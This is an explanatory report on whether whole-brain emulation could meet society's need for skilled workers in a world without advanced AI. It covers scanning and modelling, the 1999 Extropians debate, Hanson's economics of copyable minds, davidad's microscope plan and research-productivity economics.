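# Could whole-brain emulation supply enough intelligence in time without advanced AI?

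## What the question asks

Whole-brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed technology for running a copy of a brain on a computer. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on hardware large enough to hold it. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. The technology does not yet exist for any animal. Biologists have had a wiring map of one small worm since 1986, but a faithful emulation of even that worm remains elusive, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

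Whole-brain emulation interests people as a source of labour because software costs little to copy. A skilled person takes decades to train and can do only one job at a time. An emulation of that person could in principle be copied thousands of times, and each copy (also called an emulation) would already be trained. The question is whether emulations could arrive early enough, and work cheaply enough, to meet society's growing need for skilled minds in a world without advanced AI. Advanced AI here means AI that can do research and most other skilled mental work.

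### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the field's starting document, came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It describes the technologies emulation would require, the assumptions that might turn out false, and the experiments that could test them. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft.

Science fiction writers had already used the idea for decades, and in 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis. He predicted that a complete map of the human brain's cell-to-cell wiring was only a few decades away. They credit Robin Hanson with the first look, in 1994, at how copyable minds would affect an economy. Their workshop deliberately left out economics and philosophy, so the roadmap covers feasibility but has little on whether emulations could do society's work.

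Later work still draws on it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopted its definitions and measured the field's progress since it appeared in their *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting about human-level AI, relies on it for the claim that emulation is a separate route with its own bottlenecks and could advance or stall regardless of what happens in machine learning.

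### Scan, translate, run

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three capabilities, the first of which is scanning. In their base case, a laboratory preserves a brain chemically, cuts it into very thin slices and images each slice finely enough to show synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. This destroys the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two alternatives: tiny devices could replace a living brain neuron by neuron, or some future imaging method could read it without harm. He saw no technology on the horizon for harmless imaging.

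The next stage is translation. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, and people then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. To run, the model also needs each cell's type, the strength of each synapse, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore add a stage before the slicing, in which researchers record the activity of living brains. The recordings help to set the model's parameters and provide a standard for checking its behaviour.

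The last step is to run the model, and a brain model needs something to sense and something to move. Sandberg and Bostrom sketch two arrangements: a virtual body in a virtual world with links to the outside, or a robot body that sends signals to the model and takes commands from it. People deprived of sensation or movement in experiments show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, so an emulation meant to hold a job would need a body of some kind. A virtual body would presumably be enough for desk work.

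In theory, whole-brain emulation could succeed without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules that govern them would be enough, much as a scribe can copy a book in a language he cannot read. Some understanding is still needed to decide which details to record.

That decision rests on an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level between single atoms and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering. Computers have such a level, so a program that emulates an old games console can track the bits in the console's memory and ignore the currents in its chips. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants placed the level somewhere between a network of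 neurons that fire and adjust their synapses and a fuller model that also includes the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. Two participants thought early emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes.

Researchers practise on brains of very different sizes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report, gives about 300 neurons for the worm *C. elegans* and about 86 billion for a human. A fruit fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm, a mouse about 500 times as many as the fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. These ratios imply roughly 150,000 neurons for a fly and 75 million for a mouse, close to the 70 million that Schons gives for the mouse in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's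 neurons.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, so that it does the same things for the same reasons. People often use the two words interchangeably, but this report keeps them separate because the difference decides what counts as an upload.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let the brain have a state *x*, which changes with each time step according to its inputs *I*, and which produces outputs *O*:

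x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state *X*, update rule *F* and output rule *G*. The model simulates the brain if its outputs stay within a small tolerance of the brain's when both start from matching states and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* once each model state is paired with one brain state.

Taken strictly, this standard is too hard for brains to meet. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny starting differences grow until two runs diverge. But people think coherently even though their brains are noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated engineer would then make choices that the original might have made, though not exactly the ones she would have made.

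Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. It could learn the diarist's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a model trained on an engineer's reports and emails might handle the problems she had already written about, but much of an engineer's job is solving problems that nobody has written about yet. Such a model is also a product of machine learning, so it belongs on the AI side of the comparison.

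### A human brain or a particular person's

Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success distinguishes species-generic emulations from individual ones. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of normal human behaviour and can learn as humans do, but it need not reproduce any particular person's brain. An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills.

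Only an individual emulation would already know how to do things when it started running. A generic one would need an education, which could take about as long as a person's if it ran at human speed. Its owners could teach one copy and then duplicate it, which would save repeated teaching but wouldn't shorten the wait for the first copy to learn. This would also require a model that learns properly over years, which is harder to build than one that behaves plausibly for a few minutes.

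Individual emulation requires more from the scan. John Fiala, a participant in the workshop, thought that capturing what is specific to one brain would require modeling at least its firing neurons and changing synapses. Others thought it would also require modeling the electrical properties of each cell's membrane. The spinal cord learns too, so some skill lies outside the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an emulation without its original cord could spend the equivalent of months relearning to control its body, which would matter more for a surgeon than for a mathematician.

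An emulation that can perform all the tasks of a normal human job ranks higher on the same scale, and emulations that are conscious, or that are the same person as the original, rank higher still. Chalmers examines consciousness and personal identity at length and remains unsure whether a person would survive destructive uploading. The supply of skilled work depends only on whether emulations can do the job, and Sandberg and Bostrom hold that success up to that level does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption. Doubts about survival could still affect who volunteers to be scanned.

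### Two ways to be without advanced AI

"Without advanced AI" can mean that nobody has managed to invent it. It can also mean that people could build it, or nearly could, but are holding it back by law or treaty.

If AI has failed to appear, an emulation project doesn't have to finish before a rival does, but it may have fewer large computers to run on, since demand for AI pays for many of them. If governments are holding AI back, the computers may already exist, but the restraint has to last until emulation is ready. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concerns this second case. It places most of the value of early investment in emulation in a scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature, and where emulations then greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Its author thinks both conditions are unlikely.

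The question makes sense only if the rules against advanced AI don't treat an emulated human as an AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* classes emulation as an alternative path to artificial general intelligence, and a ban that defines AI by what a system can do might cover emulations too.

Narrow AI tools, software trained for one job such as tracing neurons through microscope images, remain available in both worlds. Without them, emulation would hardly be worth considering. The team that mapped the worm's 300 or so neurons found its computer inadequate and traced the cells by hand on printed micrographs, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues the project took 15 years. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to drive much of the future progress in brain mapping. The line between narrow and advanced AI is not sharp. A program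 that traces neurons is clearly a narrow tool, but a system that designs experiments, interprets the results and plans the next ones is doing research, so it is ruled out.

### Need against supply

Stated as a comparison, the question has two sides that both change over time. On one side is the skilled work society needs in a given year, *D(t)*, less what human beings can supply, *H(t)*. On the other is the number of emulations running, *N(t)*, times the output of each, *q(t)*. Emulations close the gap in any year when

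N(t) × q(t) ≥ D(t) − H(t)

A convenient unit for both the supply of intelligence and the need for it is the person-hour, the work one skilled human does in an hour. People disagree about whether to measure the need by unfilled jobs, unsolved problems or the work that a growing economy would pay for.

Available computing power limits *N*. The 2026 memo divides the world's stock of suitable chips by the number one emulation would use, then considers what share of the stock anyone would spare for emulation. Speed and quality determine *q*. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run more slowly than living brains if computing power is the scarce resource. A copy running at a tenth of human speed provides a tenth as many hours of work. A copy that cannot form new memories might be almost useless in most jobs, however fast it ran.

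Adding up hours also hides any mismatch between the skills the copies have and the skills that are needed. A thousand copies of a physicist would not reduce a shortage of anaesthetists. A project would have to scan people who have the scarce skills, or retrain the copies it has.

### What "in time" means

Whether emulation supplies enough intelligence "in time" depends partly on when the first emulation can do a skilled job, and forecasts usually predict only some version of that date. But a single emulation adds only one worker, perhaps a slow one, so how fast the number of emulations then grows can matter as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that society is short of a million full-time skilled workers, that there is enough hardware at the first success to run 100 full-speed copies for ordinary working hours, and that this capacity doubles every two years. If the shortage stayed the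 same size, it would be filled about 27 years after the first success. If hardware for a million copies already existed at the first success, the shortage could be filled as soon as the owners agreed to let it be used.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on which capability matures last. Sandberg and Bostrom reason that if it is computing power, emulations of increasingly complex animals will come before human ones, giving society some warning. If it is scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron modeling, the hardware may already be in place by then, and the move from simple brains to complex ones could be sudden. Extra funding can shorten the wait for microscopes and computers fairly readily, but it is less effective at filling gaps in the understanding of neurons.

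Whether emulation arrives early enough also depends on how much work emulations do for their cost. Once a person has been scanned and the model works, further copies need no new scan, so the ongoing expense is the computing each copy uses. As long as an hour of an emulation's work costs more than an hour of a human's, employers will use emulations mainly where no qualified human is available or the task is urgent enough to justify the price. The first human emulation could come many years before the first affordable one.

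## The doubt about uploading and the reply to it

The case against relying on emulation for skilled work has four premises:

1. The first useful human emulation arrives late, probably decades from now.
2. The number of emulations then grows slowly, because each one occupies a great deal of computing hardware.
3. Each copy does little work for what it costs to run.
4. The need for skilled minds does not wait.

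If the need could wait, a technology that came late and grew slowly might still meet it eventually. The people who developed this doubt were worried about other deadlines. In 1999 they feared a war fought with nanotechnology, and by 2026 the concern was superhuman AI. Most of what they wrote about late arrival, small numbers and high cost also applies to a shortage of skilled people, but their deadlines don't, so the last premise, that the need can't wait, requires separate evidence.

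### The 1999 argument about time

In July 1999, members of the Extropians mailing list, an email group for people who expected technology to transform human life, were debating how to survive the arrival of minds far more capable than their own. One member, who signed himself den Otter, thought it reckless to build a superhuman AI and hope for its goodwill. He wanted to develop uploading instead and, once it worked, to upload everyone in the project simultaneously. den Otter (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, accepted that holding other technologies back was extremely risky too, but he thought the alternative could do far more damage. (IA stood for intelligence amplification.)

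Brown (1999), in *RE: longevity vs singularity*, answered that uploading was much harder than its proponents realized. He recommended neural interfaces and brain enhancements, which would start to raise people's intelligence long before anyone could upload a whole brain. By helping people get more done, they would also leave a smaller shortage of skilled labor for emulations to fill.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, objected that den Otter's plan required too much of other people. In *Re: IA vs. AI* (1999), he expected the first upload in about 2040 and uploading for ordinary people in about 2060, long after the technologies he thought would decide the outcome. For the plan to work, he argued, somebody would have to prevent a nanotechnology war for 45 years, stop him from writing an AI for 40, and stop dictators from uploading themselves for 20.

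On 1 August den Otter suggested that people should at least try uploading, since a failure would lose nothing. "Nothing but time," Yudkowsky (1999) replied. "Oh, wait. We don't *have* time." He didn't object to other people working on uploading, only to slowing everything else down so that uploading could come first.

He gave several reasons besides the dates. His 2040 estimate came from Ralph Merkle's 1989 analysis, and he took it to mean an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project that would upload one person and destroy the brain in the process. He accused den Otter of imagining something like a supermarket kiosk. He also expected an AI designed from scratch to be more reliable and much cheaper than a modified upload. He thought opponents of technology would do more harm to uploading if they tried to stop both, because AI programmers can work in secret over encrypted email and an uploading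 project can't. This counts against emulation in a world that holds AI back, since a public hostile to AI might also oppose a large, visible brain-scanning laboratory.

On 28 July, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the first uploads to suicide volunteers. He later claimed that nobody could make a high-fidelity upload without help from a superhuman intelligence. If he was right, emulation cannot arrive in a world without advanced AI, however long people wait. den Otter (1999), replying on 1 August, proposed testing the procedure on animals first, reasoning that a method that worked on an ape would most likely work on a human. Neither man had experimental evidence, and the disagreement is still open because no laboratory has yet produced a faithful emulation of even a worm.

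Part of the 1999 argument is about personal survival and has no bearing on the supply of labour, which does not depend on who is uploaded first. Yudkowsky put the chance that any given list member would be among the first six uploads at one in a billion, or one per cent on an extremely optimistic view, and the chance that AI would be benevolent at at least ten per cent. He concluded that working on AI was ten times better. Hughes (1999), in the same thread, accepted the uploading odds but was unconvinced until he heard why AI was likely to be benevolent.

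Yudkowsky also shared only part of the modern doubt. He thought uploading would come too late, but that a single success would be enough. In a June 1999 message, he wrote that once you can upload one human, "you just speed up the uploadee", and radical change follows.

### The 2026 memo

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post by djbinder on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the premises about numbers and cost in full. The author used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for rough calculations and writing, and labels the appendices as Claude's work. Many of the cost and hardware estimates come from those appendices, so it is safer to treat them as rough.

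The memo is about whether emulations could make the arrival of superhuman AI safer. Its author thinks human emulation is decades away unless advanced AI comes first. The forecasts people usually quote are also for something easier than a working emulation. They concern a model that simulates a brain for a few seconds and reproduces a generic human rather than a particular one, so an emulation that an employer could use would arrive later than they suggest.

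The author estimates that one emulation would occupy tens of thousands of AI chips, so the world's entire stock could run only hundreds or a few thousand emulations. An hour of an emulation's work would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. Speed wouldn't make up the difference, because the author expects emulations to run at no more than about five times human pace.

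The author argues that purpose-built AI would do almost any mental job better and more cheaply than an emulation, but this objection doesn't apply in a world without advanced AI. The comparison with human wages still applies, although a severe shortage would raise those wages.

Another part of the case gets stronger. To run a brain for more than a few minutes, a model needs the rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience. The memo's author thinks that working out those rules requires AI close to the advanced kind, and that almost nobody is trying now. This is a milder version of what Yudkowsky said in 1999. If it is right, a world that stopped well short of advanced AI would also lack the tool it needed for emulation.

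The author concedes that the dates depend on funding. Hundreds of billions of dollars in research spending, as AI now receives, would bring emulation meaningfully closer. The author doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before advanced AI exists. But a society that badly needed skilled minds and couldn't get them from AI would have a strong reason to do so.

### Hanson's reply

The reply also has four premises. Destructive scanning requires better engineering but no new physics. Automated scanners can work in parallel, so a project with enough money can finish sooner. Once one good scan exists, its owners can copy the resulting emulation without limit. And the copies might think faster than people.

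Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) gave the economic part of this reply. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing intelligence from scratch was one of the hardest problems anyone had attempted. If so, computers could match the brain's raw power long before programmers knew how to make them think. Researchers might then copy a working brain instead. Hanson thought, as Sandberg and Bostrom later did, that they could do this without understanding how the brain thinks.

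Hanson also argued that emulations would be in demand. Without human-level AI, tools could make people far more productive, but production would still fall sharply if the people were taken away. Human thought would therefore stay valuable, and anyone who could copy a skilled worker could make a great deal of money. Even early emulations with only crude eyes and fingers could write novels or do mathematics. He expected investors to fund them, and the change to come suddenly once they did.

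His example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend her the price of a second computer brain and body so that she can make a copy of herself. The copy would start out in debt but would already know contract law. If the copy can expect to earn enough to repay the loan and still have a life worth living, the lawyer may well agree, and so may the copy when it gets the same offer. Copying continues until wages in contract law fall to the lowest level that any one uploaded lawyer will accept, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her.

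On this account, a few willing people are enough because their uploads can be copied. Hanson thought the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, as long as someone paid the factories. He expected a glut of skilled labour rather than the shortage the doubters expect, and predicted that wages would fall for both uploads and ordinary people while total wealth rose.

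He had less to offer on speed. His most striking example was an upload about 7 millimetres tall that moved and thought roughly 260 times as fast as a person, but its brain was a type of nanomechanical computer that nobody has built. He also pointed out that very fast workers would gain little at first, because most of their colleagues would be human and most of the processes they managed would run at human pace.

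### Scanning one brain for a billion dollars

In his 1994 essay, Hanson left the question of how to scan a brain to Merkle, and it came up on the Extropians list in July 2000. *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads* (Bradbury, 2000) reproduces a message in which Hanson denied that uploading needed advanced nanotechnology. He argued that scanning a single brain could be worth billions of dollars because of what its copies would earn. He compared this with the human genome, which biologists had read without nanotechnology because one genome was worth the expense.

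David Blenkinsop, another member, couldn't see how anyone would get detailed information on about a quadrillion synapses with ordinary tools. He pictured a patient with many pipettes sticking out of his skull. Robert Bradbury replied that very fine tissue slicers and electron microscopes could trace all of the connections in a dead brain. He called the result a "copyload" to distinguish it from the gradual transfer of a living mind, which he preferred but thought would need far more advanced technology. He added that if a synapse's strength depended on its chemicals as well as its shape, the job would also take many antibodies to label those chemicals. He thought that might become feasible in about ten years and would be slow and very expensive.

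Bradbury estimated that the finished map would fill 5 terabytes and that a single disk drive could hold it by 2007. But his assumptions of 60 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 84 bits per synapse give about 630 terabytes. Since he expected disk capacity to double every year, correcting the error delays his date by about seven years. It does not affect his main point that slicing and imaging could in principle produce the map.

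Hanson (2000) replied that he expected a single upload to cost less than a billion dollars and to appear well before advanced nanotechnology. He expected competition to then let the first few thousand uploads, or perhaps only the first few tens, dominate the market. The contest would be basically over by the time gradual uploading arrived.

The genome comparison works for the cost of reading but is little help in judging the later steps. Biologists could use a genome sequence as soon as they had it, but a brain scan earns nothing until somebody turns it into a model that can do a job, so an investor who paid for the scan would also be betting on that step. Hanson's price also looks low now, since Schons, whom the 2026 memo quotes, expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars.

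### Buying time with microscopes

A researcher known as davidad later added a production plan to the reply. He described it as the first concrete plan he had seen that might, with unlimited funding, produce human uploads before 2040. In the written dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an organiser who posts as jacobjacob.

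The plan uses expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell brain tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can make out its synapses. The number of microscopes follows from a short calculation:

microscopes = (tissue volume × expansion³) / (imaging speed × time allowed)

The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding it 11-fold in each direction would bring that to 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second. A project would need about 600,000 of these microscopes to image the whole volume in ten years. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, not including research, staff or buildings.

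The number of microscopes needed is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so a project could finish in five years instead of ten by buying twice as many. This is the simplest example of the premise that spending more money saves time. At one microscope per square metre, the 600,000 microscopes would cover about as much floor as Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. The participants imagined spreading them over 10 to 100 sites and working up from an initial six, scanning a larger brain at each stage.

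They also expected the price to fall. If each doubling of the number built cuts the unit price by a fifth, then after the 19 doublings needed to reach 600,000, the last microscopes would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. This probably overstates the fall, because manufacturers already sell these microscopes and so some of the doublings have already happened.

Imaging the brain with a synchrotron may be cheaper. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, which pass through thick tissue and allow much faster imaging. By davidad's figures, 300 X-ray stations at $10 million each could image a human brain in ten years for $3 billion, provided that imaging became ten times faster, which he thought further research could achieve. Logan Collins, who presented a version of this method at the same workshop as davidad, has since worked on a plan to image a human brain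 in one year.

X-rays can distinguish very few chemical labels. davidad thought it about 70 per cent likely that proteins in the membranes of neurons would be an obstacle, because dozens of kinds affect how a cell responds and a scan of its shape alone might miss them. X-ray scanning works only if the shape of a cell and the size of its synapses are enough to predict which proteins it has. Testing that would first require the slower labelling method, at least on samples from every region of the brain.

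Money is less useful for working out what researchers should look for with the microscopes. One participant in the dialogue worried that researchers could collect enormous amounts of data, adjust their models until they fitted, and still not know what was missing. According to the memo, fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, and a field that small can't absorb a billion dollars quickly because training people and building laboratories takes years.

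davidad himself has stopped pursuing the idea. In a comment under the dialogue he wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He added that even uploads that could learn would not, in his view, save the world from the dangers of AI. The second reason has no force when the question is who will do skilled work. The first has a good deal, as the next premise shows.

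### What copying does and doesn't solve

Copying is the most important premise of the reply, because it turns an enormous expense into one that many workers share. If *F* is the cost of the first scan and its working model, *n* is the number of copies and *r* is the cost of running one copy over its working life, then the average cost of a copy is

F/n + r

Spread over a million copies, davidad's $120 billion for microscopes comes to $120,000 each, which is cheap for a trained professional. But the memo's author thinks all the world's AI chips could run roughly 5,000 copies at most in 2027, and at that number the microscopes would cost $24 million per copy. Each copy also needs its own computers, however many copies there are.

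Hanson's rule leads to the same limit. In his scenario, investors pay for another copy only if it can earn more than it costs. At the prices in the 2026 memo, no copy of a contract lawyer could do that, so copying would stop almost as soon as it started. Hanson assumed for illustration that a brain needs 10^15 instructions a second, while the memo's estimate is at least 300 times higher. Most of the difference between his population explosion and the memo's few thousand copies comes from the price of hardware, so both could be right about how copying works.

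Hanson also argued that if politics delayed uploading, computers would keep improving in the meantime, so copies would be cheaper and faster when they came. Emulations that arrive late may therefore multiply quickly, which makes it harder to hold both of the doubt's first two premises in their strongest form. Hanson's argument assumes that somebody keeps paying for better computers.

The other limit is variety of skills. Hanson admitted that a large family of copies would think too much alike to do well in trades that depend on creativity. He thought sameness might be an advantage in trades like law, where clients value a reputation that every copy shares. The copies would also share the original's mistakes, so a second opinion from another copy would be less useful than one from a different person.

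Hanson's remedy was retraining, with investors lending copies the money to learn any trade that paid well enough. But he observed that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, which takes time even for a fast thinker. The remedy fails completely if davidad is right that early uploads couldn't learn. One participant in the discussion of davidad's plan imagined uploading a mathematics olympiad gold medallist on the way into the exam, and guessed that the copy could still pass. Another replied that a physicist frozen in the same way might know a great deal of string theory but couldn't write the groundbreaking papers that the living physicist can. Such copies would be useful for work the original had already mastered, but each new skill would need a new scan.

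New scans are expensive too. If an array of microscopes takes ten years to scan one brain, a project that wanted a dozen specialists within that decade would need twelve arrays. Later arrays would cost less than the first, and the most difficult part of the modeling might not need repeating. The memo's author thinks people differ mainly in their wiring, so the rules by which neurons change could largely be worked out just once for the whole field. Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, but whether a few dozen is enough depends on how well the copies learn.

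Projects would also have to find suitable volunteers. den Otter was confident that keen gamers would queue up. In the comments on davidad's plan, one person offered to volunteer if he were about to die of cancer anyway, and another replied that a project can use only people with something to contribute, which leaves a narrow group. Copying makes this less of a problem, because each trade needs only one willing expert. But the volunteer has to agree to the copying as well as the scan, and Hanson feared that a single stolen copy could lead to millions of enslaved ones. An expert who took that risk seriously might refuse to let anyone transmit her copies over a network, or refuse to volunteer at all.

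### Emulation as a hedge

Someone can accept most of the doubt and still want to fund the work. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI companies are using up one-time gains this decade. Spending on computers can't keep multiplying once a single cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and chip designers can specialize their chips for AI only once. Koene reasons that if those gains run out before advanced AI appears, hiring human researchers would be cheaper than enlarging the machines further, and progress would have to come from new ideas.

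Koene thinks those ideas may have to come from the brain and the way its parts work together. He wants emulations detailed enough for researchers to follow one thought through the circuits that produce it. Since people will know within a few years whether AI has stalled, he recommends starting now.

Koene's plan is a hedge against the failure of AI research, and it is meant to produce better AI. It could help if AI stalls and nobody objects to restarting it. But if governments are deliberately holding AI back, the insights he hopes for are what they are trying to prevent, and the plan helps with skilled work only if the research produces usable emulations.

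Supporters of davidad's plan hope for a different benefit, which is to copy AI safety researchers and run the copies faster. The dialogue's organiser took the plan up because it was "huge if true", and a plan with a very large potential benefit can be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. By the same reasoning, even a modest chance of being able to copy experts might justify some spending to address a shortage of skilled people.

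Critics reply that an emulation project is much more likely to produce a partial result than a complete one. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would mainly give AI developers new ideas. A commenter on the essay mostly agreed but made an exception for mapping whole brains, which he considered beneficial in itself. If he is right, a cautious funder could pay for scanning, though scanning without modeling wouldn't produce any emulated workers.

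The case for emulation as a hedge also depends on how much is spent. The memo's author roughly estimated how much early spending on emulation would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and concluded that $10 million might be worthwhile but $1 billion would not be. The author reasoned that early spending helps only if a ban on AI lasts long enough for emulation to be ready with that spending, but collapses before emulation would have arrived without it. A shortage of skilled people would change this result. Each year without enough doctors or engineers does harm of its own, so getting emulation earlier would be worth paying for even if the ban never collapsed.

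### Where the views part

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both expect the first scans to destroy the brain, and both accept that software can be copied. They disagree, or lack evidence, on these points:

- How fast the need for skilled thinking grows. The doubt depends on a shortage that becomes serious before emulation can respond, and neither the 1999 messages nor the 2026 memo tries to show that there will be one.
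- How fast a project could scan a human brain. Advocates treat this mainly as a matter of how many scanners it can buy, and doubters emphasise the trained people and trial runs that it also needs.
- Whether fast scanning needs nanotechnology. Hanson and Bradbury thought that slicing and imaging would be enough, while Blenkinsop couldn't see how ordinary tools would collect so much detail.
- Whether researchers can turn a brain map into a mind that learns, and whether they can do it without help from advanced AI.
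- What it costs to run a copy, and how much work the copy does in return. Hanson's explosion of copies needs cheap hardware, and the memo's author expects the hardware to be very expensive.
- Whether emulation or advanced AI comes first and, if governments hold AI back, whether they can do so for long enough.

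## How fast the need for skilled thinking grows

Judging whether emulation would meet a shortage of skilled minds requires measuring the shortage. Job vacancies are a poor measure because they rise and fall with wages and the business cycle, and employers rarely advertise for work that nobody knows how to do. Economists have better measures for research. They can estimate how many researchers an economy needs to keep improving at a steady rate, and how that number has changed over the decades. But research is only part of the demand, and these figures would not show a shortage of nurses or electricians.

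### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

For a whole economy, growth means growth in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher is adding less to growth.

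Bloom and colleagues made this calculation for the US economy, for particular products and industries, and for individual firms. Their best-known case is computer chips. For decades chip makers doubled the density of their chips about every two years, but the latest doublings took more than 18 times as many researchers as those of the early 1970s. That means research effort doubled about every ten years. Emulations run on chips, so without advanced AI, making their hardware cheaper would take a fast-growing number of engineers.

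Research productivity across the US economy fell 41-fold over roughly seven decades from the 1930s, or about 5 per cent a year, halving every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, cites the 41-fold fall as a sign of slowing progress.

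The 13-year figure depends on how much growth people want. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the estimate, gives the underlying relationship as an equation. In the version that Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses,

growth rate of A = α × N^λ / A^β

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, *N* is the number of people producing them, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows, and *λ* is below one if people duplicate each other's work. For *A* to grow at a steady rate *g*, *N* has to grow at a rate of *βg/λ*.

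Case studies by Bloom and colleagues put *β* at about 3 when *λ* is 1, so research effort must grow three times as fast as productivity. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows 5.3 per cent a year, enough to support productivity growth of nearly 1.8 per cent. Jones starts his illustrations from productivity growth of 1 per cent. Sustaining that rate requires effort to grow only 3 per cent a year, doubling every 23 years.

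### Fewer people to do the research

Without emulation or advanced AI, the number of researchers can keep growing only if the population grows or a larger share of it does research. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to sustain itself. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones uses, the United States had 1.8, China 1.7, Japan 1.4, and Italy and Spain 1.3.

Jones asks what happens to growth if the world's population shrinks indefinitely. In his basic model everyone produces some ideas while working, so fewer people means fewer ideas. Living standards keep rising for a while and then level off, as the population dwindles towards nothing. He calls this the Empty Planet result. Income per person settles at

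y* = y₀ × (1 + g / (γη))^(γ/λ)

where *y₀* is today's income, *g* is today's growth rate, *η* is the yearly rate of population decline, and *γ* combines the exponents above into a single number of about one third. If growth starts at 1 per cent and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, income levels off at 60 to 90 per cent above today's. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would level off at 170 per cent above.

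Jones says the stock of ideas would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level, which is what his formula gives for a population shrinking by half a per cent a year. If the population shrank by 1 per cent a year, the formula would give about 49 to 73 years.

In this model, living standards stagnate if the population shrinks, but if it stays constant they rise without limit, though ever more slowly. The model does not include emulations, but if they produced ideas as people do, enough of them to offset the population decline would prevent stagnation. Jones also considers a version in which parents choose how many children to have. In that version, a society that leaves low fertility uncorrected for too long can reach a point after which even the best policy leaves the population shrinking toward zero.

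Robin Hanson, who made the economic case for emulation in 1994, has argued in later blog posts that innovation would nearly stop in a shrinking world economy. He expects it to resume once high-fertility groups such as the Amish have grown large enough to reverse the decline. Jones mentions a similar possibility, that groups like Israel's ultraorthodox community, which has had more than seven children per woman in recent decades, could eventually make up most of the population.

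### Complexity and the ingenuity gap

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure, all of which take resources to maintain. People tend to use the solutions that need the fewest resources first, so each further layer of complexity brings a smaller benefit. Eventually maintenance uses so many resources that few are left for dealing with the next shock. Tainter's examples include the western Roman Empire, which met invasions with a larger army and bureaucracy and paid for them with heavier taxes and debased coins.

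In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that the need for ingenuity, meaning ideas that help solve practical problems, may outgrow the supply. He thought the need rises as populations grow, use more resources and depend on faster and more tightly connected systems. He distinguished technical ingenuity, such as a new crop variety, from social ingenuity, which produces the laws and institutions that get the crop planted.

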